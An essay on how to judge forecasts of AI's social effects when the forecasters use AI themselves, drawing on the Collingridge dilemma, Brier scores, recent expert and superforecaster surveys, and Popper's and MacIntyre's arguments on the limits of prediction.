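# Forecasting transformative technology when the technology shapes the forecaster's judgement

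## The question and the terms it needs

Technology assessment is the attempt to work out what a new technology will do to a society, and whether that would be good, early enough for the answer to be useful. It began in the United States in the 1960s, with subjects such as supersonic aircraft and genetic screening. Unlike the assessors of supersonic aircraft, people who assess artificial intelligence (AI) use the technology all day, including to do the assessing.

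Suppose a parliamentary committee must forecast how AI will change work and education over the next ten years. Its members ask a chatbot to summarise the studies they have no time to read, and they compare AI systems by the test scores that developers publish. One member's children do their homework with an AI tutor, and an AI model writes the first draft of the report. The committee concludes that by 2036 most pupils will learn mainly from AI tutors and will be better off for it. How far should anyone trust that conclusion? The members know more about AI than people who have never used it. But some of what they know came through the systems they are judging, and none of them could say exactly which part.

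### Forecasts, evaluations, influence and bias

The committee's sentence contains two claims. The first, that most pupils will learn mainly from AI tutors, is a forecast of what will happen. The second, that they will be better off, is at least partly an evaluation of whether that outcome would be good. Two members can agree on the forecast but disagree on the evaluation if one cares most about exam results and the other thinks children sometimes need to struggle alone with a hard problem.

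If the committee worded its forecast precisely enough, somebody can check it in 2036 by counting the pupils. There is no comparable way to check the evaluation. People in 2036 will have opinions about AI tutors, but they will have lived with them for ten years, and it is debatable whether that will make them better or worse judges.

The assessor is the person or group that makes the forecast or the evaluation. Influence is any effect of the technology on the assessor's judgement, and bias is influence that moves the judgement away from the truth. For example, a teacher on the committee is influenced if they spend a year marking essays with AI and then double their earlier estimate of the hours that AI will save in schools. If other schools do save those hours, the teacher learned something. If they don't, because the teacher is unusually good with software and has small classes, the experience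 produced a bias, though to the teacher it feels the same as learning.

So evidence that AI changed a forecast is not by itself evidence that it made the forecast worse. A committee that banned AI from its offices to protect its independence would lose the teacher's year of experience, and could easily produce a less accurate forecast. The word "bias" is harder to apply to evaluations, because philosophers disagree about whether there are truths about what is good that an evaluation could get wrong.

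### The Collingridge dilemma

Technology assessors had trouble with timing long before AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which combines an information problem and a power problem. The information problem is that nobody can tell what a young technology will do to society, so nobody knows what to change about it. In Collingridge's words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Nordmann 2010, *A forensics of wishing*). The power problem is that by the time the harm is plain, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

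The car shows both halves. In July 1906 Colonel Warde, a member of the British Parliament, complained to the government that dust from motor traffic endangered health and damaged property. According to Hansard (1906), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister, John Burns, replied that he had passed such complaints to a Royal Commission on Motor Cars. Two years later Harold Cox asked Burns to consider banning from public highways any vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour on level ground, because of the dust and ruined road surfaces (Hansard, 1908).

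A limit of that kind would have inconvenienced few people in 1908, when car ownership was rare. Some members probably worried about accidents as well, but they could not have described a country that had arranged its towns, jobs and shopping around driving. *Traffic in Towns*, a British report from the early 1960s, put road deaths in 1962 at 6,709, including 761 children. Car-owners would have had to accept the fifteen-mile-an-hour limit, and the report predicted that they would soon be a majority of voters and that governments would be more and more preoccupied with what they wanted.

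But early ignorance does not explain every late response. Experts in the United States warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would damage health, and an alcohol additive that worked equally well was available. American industry chose lead anyway, and Europe only phased it out between 1998 and 2005. According to the European Environment Agency, industry and the scientists it sponsored did almost all the research on leaded petrol for several decades. Genus and Stirling describe the related "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field. The findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a wrong limit for safe exposure. Waiting does not solve this kind of problem, because what people learn depends on who supplies the information. Leaded petrol may be the closer precedent of the two for a committee that gets part of its information about AI from AI.

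The dilemma is false in its most extreme form, which holds that society can never control a technology in time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points to forty years in which industrial countries cut pollution and made flying safer while technology kept changing. Many harms reach people by familiar routes. For example, a new engine that burns fuel still produces fumes that regulators know how to measure. The article finds control much harder where a risk depends on how people and institutions respond to an invention, and where the technology is a loose, expanding set of capabilities that nobody can define well. AI in offices and schools fits both descriptions. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a 2026 work on AI policy, applies the dilemma to generative AI, which produces text and images, because companies released it faster than governments made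 policy and many of its risks became apparent only after wide use.

One way out is to forecast earlier and better. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes this option as working out, as soon as possible, which futures might follow from a technology with and without regulation. Nordmann thinks this ambition is confused, because creating the conditions in which a future takes place is different from steering that future. Anyone who takes this option, as the committee must, depends heavily on the quality of the forecaster's judgement.

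The original dilemma doesn't account for observers who are part of the society they study. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, break it into assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and note that all of them picture society from the outside, much as an engineer looks at a machine tool. But in one of Collingridge's own cases, the observers influenced what they were observing. Energy planners expected demand to grow and built power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply and demand grew, so the forecast looked sound, but it had itself changed demand. The committee also has the reverse worry, that the technology it is forecasting is changing the committee's own judgement.

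### Transformative AI

A transformative technology is one that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and transformative AI is AI that would do this. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines it more loosely in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* as AI that would bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He particularly has in mind AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. AI could reorganise a lot of office work and schooling without changing society on that scale, so a forecast about the committee's subject can differ from a forecast of transformative AI.

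Karnofsky explains why forecasts of transformative AI are unlike ordinary ones. An election forecaster has hundreds of polls, a record of how well past polls did, a fixed date for the vote, and an agreed definition of winning. Someone who forecasts transformative AI looks decades ahead, without many similar past forecasts to check against or a yearly measure of how transformative AI has become. Karnofsky still sees hope for the task and compares it to heating water. At 150 degrees Fahrenheit the water shows no bubbles, but a person with a thermometer who knows that water boils at 212 can see what is coming.

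Forecasters have no agreed measure of AI progress. Karnofsky has often heard one AI researcher call a result huge and another call the same result minor. The forecaster therefore has to rely on intuition and judgement about which facts matter. This makes the question of influence more pressing for AI than for elections, because a forecaster's impressions can change a forecast based mostly on judgement much more than one that is mostly arithmetic on polls.

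### Scoring a forecast

Judgement can still have a track record. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament between 2011 and 2015 in which teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, a team at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley, outperformed many of its rivals, according to an article for the Society of Actuaries (2015). The project found that some of its volunteers were exceptionally good and named them superforecasters. The word now means a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in such tournaments. That record is mostly on geopolitical questions and does not by itself show how well the person will forecast AI.

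The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives the formula as (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster stated and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast that was certain and wrong. A forecaster's score over many questions is the average of the individual scores.

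Suppose three people forecast the same event at 2.3%, 8.6% and 50%, and the event happens. The first two figures are real forecasts from a tournament that covered AI progress. The person who said 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person who said 8.6% gave the event nearly four times as much probability as the person who said 2.3%, but scores almost as badly. The person who said 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. That makes 0.25 a useful baseline, since anyone can get it by answering 50% to every question.

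Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the true chance is p, their expected score from stating f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when f equals p, so the best policy is to state p. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would remove this incentive. The expected score would then be p + f(1 − 2p), and someone who believed in a 30% chance would do best to announce 0%.

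A related idea is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. If half the events in a set happen, a person who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely. Good forecasters also give high probabilities to the things that happen and low ones to the things that don't, and the Brier score rewards both skills.

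Calibration also explains why one miss is weak evidence of poor judgement. A perfectly calibrated person who says 2.3% should expect to see the event about once in every 43 such forecasts. A score of 0.95 on a single question might come from poor judgement or bad luck, and only a series of questions can show which. Readers of the committee's ten-year forecast will have only one outcome to check, in 2036, and even then the half of the forecast about pupils being better off will not get a Brier score.

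### Four things a technology can alter in an assessor

Readers of the committee's report have no score to go by, so they have to ask how the members reached their view. AI could have altered that view at four points.

It could have altered the concepts they used. If members come to think of teaching as giving explanations, because that is what AI tutors do, they will ask whether pupils get good explanations and may forget to ask what else a teacher does.

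AI could have altered the experience that members drew on. Those who use it every day know first-hand where it helps and where it fails in their own jobs, but those jobs are not much like a warehouse worker's job or a seven-year-old's daily life.

The technology can also influence the committee through the advice its members receive. When a member asks a chatbot which studies matter, or lets it draft a paragraph on job losses, what it writes becomes part of the committee's reasoning alongside the advice of human experts. The member may not remember later which ideas came from the chatbot and which from the experts.

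Finally, AI could have altered the values they applied. A member who has grown used to instant, patient, private help may come to prize those qualities in a school and care less about others. The technology would then have changed the standard used to judge it, which is a further problem alongside the information problem and the power problem.

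## How well people have forecast AI so far

One way to judge how far to trust the committee is to check how well similar forecasts from a few years ago scored. Most forecasts with known outcomes are about what AI systems can do, such as pass a test, and far fewer are about AI's effects on schools, jobs or public opinion.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

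AI improved faster than both groups had expected. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. MATH contains competition problems for school pupils, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. A fourth question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

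| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scoring these figures as forecasts of four yes-or-no events gives the superforecasters an average Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 baseline. That comparison is a little harsh because all four results depended on how fast AI models improved between 2022 and 2025, so a person who misjudged that would miss on every question.

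Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, and the actual scores on the MATH benchmark were far higher than most forecasters had thought likely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

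Across all 38 questions in the persuasion tournament, though, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The climate questions probably help to explain this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

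In both fields, the specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. People who work with a technology may know more about it or may just be more enthusiastic about it, and we can't tell which from their forecasts until the results are known.

The institute also pooled the forecasts by taking the median, or middle answer. The pooled forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. It still didn't beat a formula that extended the existing trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a formula that assumed no change. Many of the questions favoured both formulas because they were about rare disasters that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, pooling members' estimates and plotting the trend are worth a committee's time, since both take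 little effort.

These results did not settle the tournament's main disagreement, which was about long-run danger. Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views of the risks by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found that the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. In a later collaboration, people who disagreed about AI risk looked for near-term questions that might change their minds.

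### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better a few years later, when they predicted over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would stand by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped review the answers.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
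| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts were very close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench but 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents guessed too low on Cybench partly because they thought AI companies would not want to publish high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny.

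The respondents were mostly junior people in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines only after 2030 were at least as accurate on the survey's questions as those who expected them sooner, so the results don't show that enthusiasts forecast better. The respondents also had an easier task than the tournament's participants did in 2022. They were looking one year ahead, and while the survey was open OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

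A wider comparison still finds that most people were too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, so reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. In a March 2025 article, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human mental work, by 2030. Critics called that hype, but Todd now finds that the article's numbers were too low.

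Superforecasters have a good record on geopolitical questions, but they have not done as well at forecasting AI benchmarks. They are still the standard of comparison on general questions, although AI models have probably caught up with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### A panel of experts

In June 2025 the institute launched LEAP, a project that asks the same people for forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Its 339 experts include much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and AI policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy and for the best written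 explanations. AI models help human judges choose the best explanations, so they already play a small part in judging arguments about AI.

The experts generally expect more from AI than the public does. In 2025 the median expert forecast that Americans would use generative AI in 18% of their working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public said 10%. The median expert also forecast that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters.

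Leaders of AI companies expect far more from AI than any of these groups do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk agreed with a social media user who wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

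Company leaders have inside knowledge, but they also have investors to impress. LEAP's industry members don't stand out from its economists and policy researchers, which suggests that working in the industry isn't enough to raise a person's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found statistically significant differences in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. With groups of this size, they could have missed a modest effect, and people who agree to answer monthly surveys may be unusual in other ways.

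Some of LEAP's forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader replied that this was less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. The new model solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

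The Forecasting Research Institute asked about longer timelines in April and May 2026 and published the answers in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey used a scale from the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts who had also answered nine months earlier raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's forecast hardly changed. Levels 9 and 10 together correspond roughly to transformative AI, and the experts' average probability for the two was 35%.

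The same survey asked about AGI, which the institute defined as an affordable AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Someone who gave both answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, rather than 50%.

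AI also nearly reached one of this survey's forecasts ahead of time. The institute asked what length of software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR, which measures this, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

### The Riemann hypothesis and one early success

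In 2025 LEAP's panelists also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of these seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving 10% or less and another quarter giving 50% or more.

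On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, by Understanding AI (November 2026). The proof is written so that a computer can check every step, and it passed.

A single outcome cannot show that the median expert was wrong to forecast 10% or 20%, but it can show which forecasters deserve more trust. Suppose a reader in 2025 trusted two forecasters equally, and one gave the event a 10% chance of happening by 2030 while the other gave it 50%. If the proof counts, the second forecaster gave five times as much probability to what happened, so the reader's odds in favour of that forecaster should move from even to five to one, or about 83% against 17%. With forecasts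 of 20% and 40%, the odds would move only to two to one, which is weak evidence.

The proof is stronger evidence when considered alongside the Olympiad, LiveCodeBench and Cybench results, which forecasters also underestimated. But these successes are all in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. They give good reason to raise forecasts of AI in those fields, but much less reason to raise forecasts about schools.

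LEAP's question can stay open for years after a computer has checked a proof. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only after a recognised outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Five specialists must then judge whether the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. Mayland gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% was low mainly because of the two-year rule.

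A proof released in November 2026 cannot meet that rule before late 2028. On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will therefore resolve as "no", and his 2% forecast will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. A forecaster who foresaw the proof but overlooked the rule and said 90% would score 0.81, despite understanding AI's progress in mathematics better than almost anyone on the panel.

Small changes in a question can matter as much as the rules for settling it. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), and their median forecast was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, so this proof may not count.

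### How wording moves the date

The largest known effect of wording on AI forecasts appears in surveys of machine learning researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The group asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same question about every occupation.

In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The latest edition, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. Those dates are now 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

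An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks of every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. The survey reports that the reason for such a large gap is unknown. Perhaps the word "task" makes people think of something like a benchmark, while "occupation" makes them picture a particular person, such as a nurse, and everything that person does in a day.

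For comparison, the date for all tasks moved by 19 years between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, from 2061 to 2042. AI went from poor translation to fluent conversation in that time, but this changed the answers much less than the choice between two words did. A committee that asks its members when AI could do everything a teacher does in the classroom might get a very different date by asking when AI could replace teachers.

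The choice of respondents also matters. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. It thinks staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it found its names. LEAP's experts gave a later date, 2050, for an AGI that needs no physical skills, which ought to be easier to build than a machine that can do every task. Anyone who quotes one of these dates should also say who gave it and exactly what they were asked.

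### From capability to social change

These benchmark results all came as numbers within a few years, but social change is slower and harder to agree on. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents underestimated spending on AI and overestimated public concern about it. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and they reached $30.4 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data for projecting trends in such effects.

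Sometimes the outcome depends on a company's decision. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear threats would go up, and it did. They gave a 40% chance that the rating for the risk of AI being too persuasive would go up, but OpenAI dropped that category, so nobody could score those forecasts.

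LEAP had trouble measuring even the present. Panelists forecasting AI use at work saw a starting figure of 2% of working hours. The researchers who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. LEAP also asked what share of lesson time American pupils would spend with AI tutors or teaching tools, which is close to the parliamentary committee's question. The institute discarded the answers because panelists had understood the question in opposite ways.

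LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into weeks and outperforms every freelance programmer. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

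The first version of the paper presented these figures as probabilities, and journalists copied them. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* said the experts gave the industry's timeline a 23% chance. Critics objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. Two panelists could both answer 23% but expect different things. One might be certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid", and so think it almost impossible that "rapid" will be the most common choice. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody chooses "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise.

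The institute accepted the objection and changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Critics also complained that the slow scenario already assumes a good deal of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that panelists had no slower option. One of the paper's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow".

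The correction changed how the result was described, but not how the question will resolve. At the end of 2030 the institute will ask its panel for a verdict, and by then the panelists will have lived and worked with AI for five more years. They may have grown so used to it that rapid progress seems moderate. Or they may have learned from daily use that the systems are less capable than they look, which would make their verdict more accurate. The AGI question has the same weakness, because it resolves when more than half of the panel agrees. The LEAP question closest to transformative AI is the one about AI's effect on society by 2040, which the institute does not plan to score because it considers the answer inherently subjective.

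### Forecasts of the economic effects

Economic statistics offer a firmer way to settle forecasts of social change. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's effect on the American economy. Respondents were asked for separate forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. This distinguishes disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what a given level of capability would do to the economy, two questions that people often confuse.

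In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement summarises forecasts of economic growth in which most participants expected AI to have modest effects. Slow AI progress would add essentially nothing, and moderate progress would add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Rapid progress would bring a substantial gain, but only the AI experts expected growth above 4% a year. Klement suspects they were partly promoting their own business. They may also know something about the technology that economists don't. Growth figures for the next few years will help decide between these explanations only if AI progress is rapid.

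The economists also forecast labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025. By 2050 they expected it to be 59.2% with slow AI progress, 57% with moderate progress and 55% with rapid progress, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Their uncertainty within the rapid scenario was much larger than the differences between the scenarios, so even knowing that AI would advance rapidly would leave them unsure what participation to expect. Their range for that scenario ran from 45.5%, more than a quarter below the 2025 level, to 61%, close to that level.

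## Why some social consequences may be impossible to foresee

Better data might narrow the economists' range for 2050, but some philosophers have argued that no amount of data would let anyone foresee where a society is going, because that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Social scientists also worry that people react to forecasts and so change what happens. If either problem were as serious as it first sounds, there would be little point in the parliamentary committee's work.

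### Popper's argument about knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had a proof. He sketched it in 1957 in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which also opens the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo* (1972). "Historicism" was his name for the belief that history follows laws or patterns, and that social scientists can find them and use them to predict what comes next. Marxism was a main target. The core of the argument is short:

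1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The first premise is hard to deny, and Popper pointed out that even people who regard ideas as a by-product of material conditions have to accept it. The argument depends mainly on the second, which he found convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, nobody can have tomorrow's knowledge today. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, gives the internet as an example. If anyone in 1957 had had a clear idea of what the internet was and how it would work, that idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

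Popper admitted that this was not yet a logical proof. In a longer argument elsewhere, he tried to prove that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a computer that tries to work out today what it will calculate tomorrow has to do tomorrow's calculation first, and by the time it finishes, the answer is no longer a prediction. A second computer could perhaps forecast the first one's results, but Popper also applied his argument to whole societies of predictors that forecast one another, where there is no outside society to make the forecast.

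Even if the proof works, it rules out less than the third line suggests. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished these conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse only because the solar system, unlike modern society, is isolated and repeats itself. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change.

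Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that nobody knows yet, then nobody knows them. A teacher could truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but that wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article still expects future discoveries to surprise people, as past ones did. That expectation seems very well founded, but it rests on experience rather than logic.

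The bigger gap is between the second premise and the conclusion. People can know something about a future world without knowing the discoveries it will contain. A doctor in 1900 who could not have described penicillin could still have looked at falling death rates and forecast, correctly, that infections would kill a smaller share of people in 1950. *On an argument for the impossibility of prediction in the social sciences* makes a related argument against Popper and others, that an "original act" can be defined so strictly that nobody could predict it, but social developments don't depend on acts of that kind.

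### MacIntyre's wheel and Vinge's greater minds

Alasdair MacIntyre's version of the argument, in *After Virtue* (1981), is harder to answer. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarises it with the example of a person in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When listeners ask what a wheel is, the person describes a round thing that turns on an axle, and has now invented the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict. Popper's forecaster at least knew what question to ask. A Stone Age forecaster would not have known to ask when the wheel would arrive, so nobody could have run a survey on it.

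AI research has had several episodes of this kind. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, and assumed that a programmer would have to write the rules for each task. Machine learning soon made that assumption wrong. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, also reproduces a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, which dominated discussion of AI nine years later. Anyone who extended its trends would have missed all four.

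MacIntyre named three other sources of unpredictability: chance, the game-like way people respond to one another, and each person's own undecided choices. For example, a minister who is still deciding whether to restrict AI in schools can't forecast the decision, because a sincere forecast would amount to making it. MacIntyre still accepted that much of social life is predictable. *Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's summary, lists schedules, statistical regularities, the laws of nature, and social causes such as the effect of a person's status on their opportunities.

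In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre concluded that scientific explanation in these fields is bound to fail because their subjects lack the necessary kind of predictability. In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), the philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of this but thought the argument didn't need unpredictability. He traced the unpredictability of many human events to the way people's understanding of themselves helps make the events what they are. For example, whether a pupil who gets an AI model to outline an essay is cheating or studying depends partly on what pupils and teachers think an essay is for. A forecast of how much cheating there will be in 2036 therefore depends on what they will think an essay is for in 2036.

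In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a reason to treat AI as a special case. He argued that once minds greater than human ones exist, they will drive further progress, and people's existing models of the future will stop working. A person can't work out what a much cleverer mind will think of, because anyone who could do that would be just as clever.

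But Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so he thought people could forecast its arrival even if they couldn't forecast what came next. People can sometimes forecast what comes next too. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict the result with near certainty, because the beginner knows the grandmaster is trying to win. If people didn't know what a greater mind was trying to do, they could infer much less about the outcome from its capability. Vinge's limit therefore depends on how well people understand the goals of AI, as well as on how intelligent it becomes.

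### Forecasting without the details

Experts in 2025 could estimate when AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem without knowing how any solution would go, because mathematicians had stated the problems long before. Even the Stone Age case looks less hopeless if the question is about a purpose, since somebody with no concept of the wheel could still have asked whether people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Similarly, Mises Wire notes that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make it.

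Forecasters can also estimate when a discovery will come while knowing almost nothing about it. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes a report that considered only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. The report's method extends an old calculation of the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. In the simplest version, after n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). If AI research began in 1956, there had been 65 years of failure by 2021, and the chance of success by 2036 was 15/81, or about 19%.

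That formula's estimates are too high, since it would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year. The report's more careful version gave a best guess of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. These figures date from 2021 and are now only of historical interest. The method still shows that a person can estimate when something will happen without knowing how, but it doesn't help at all in predicting what AGI would then do to schools.

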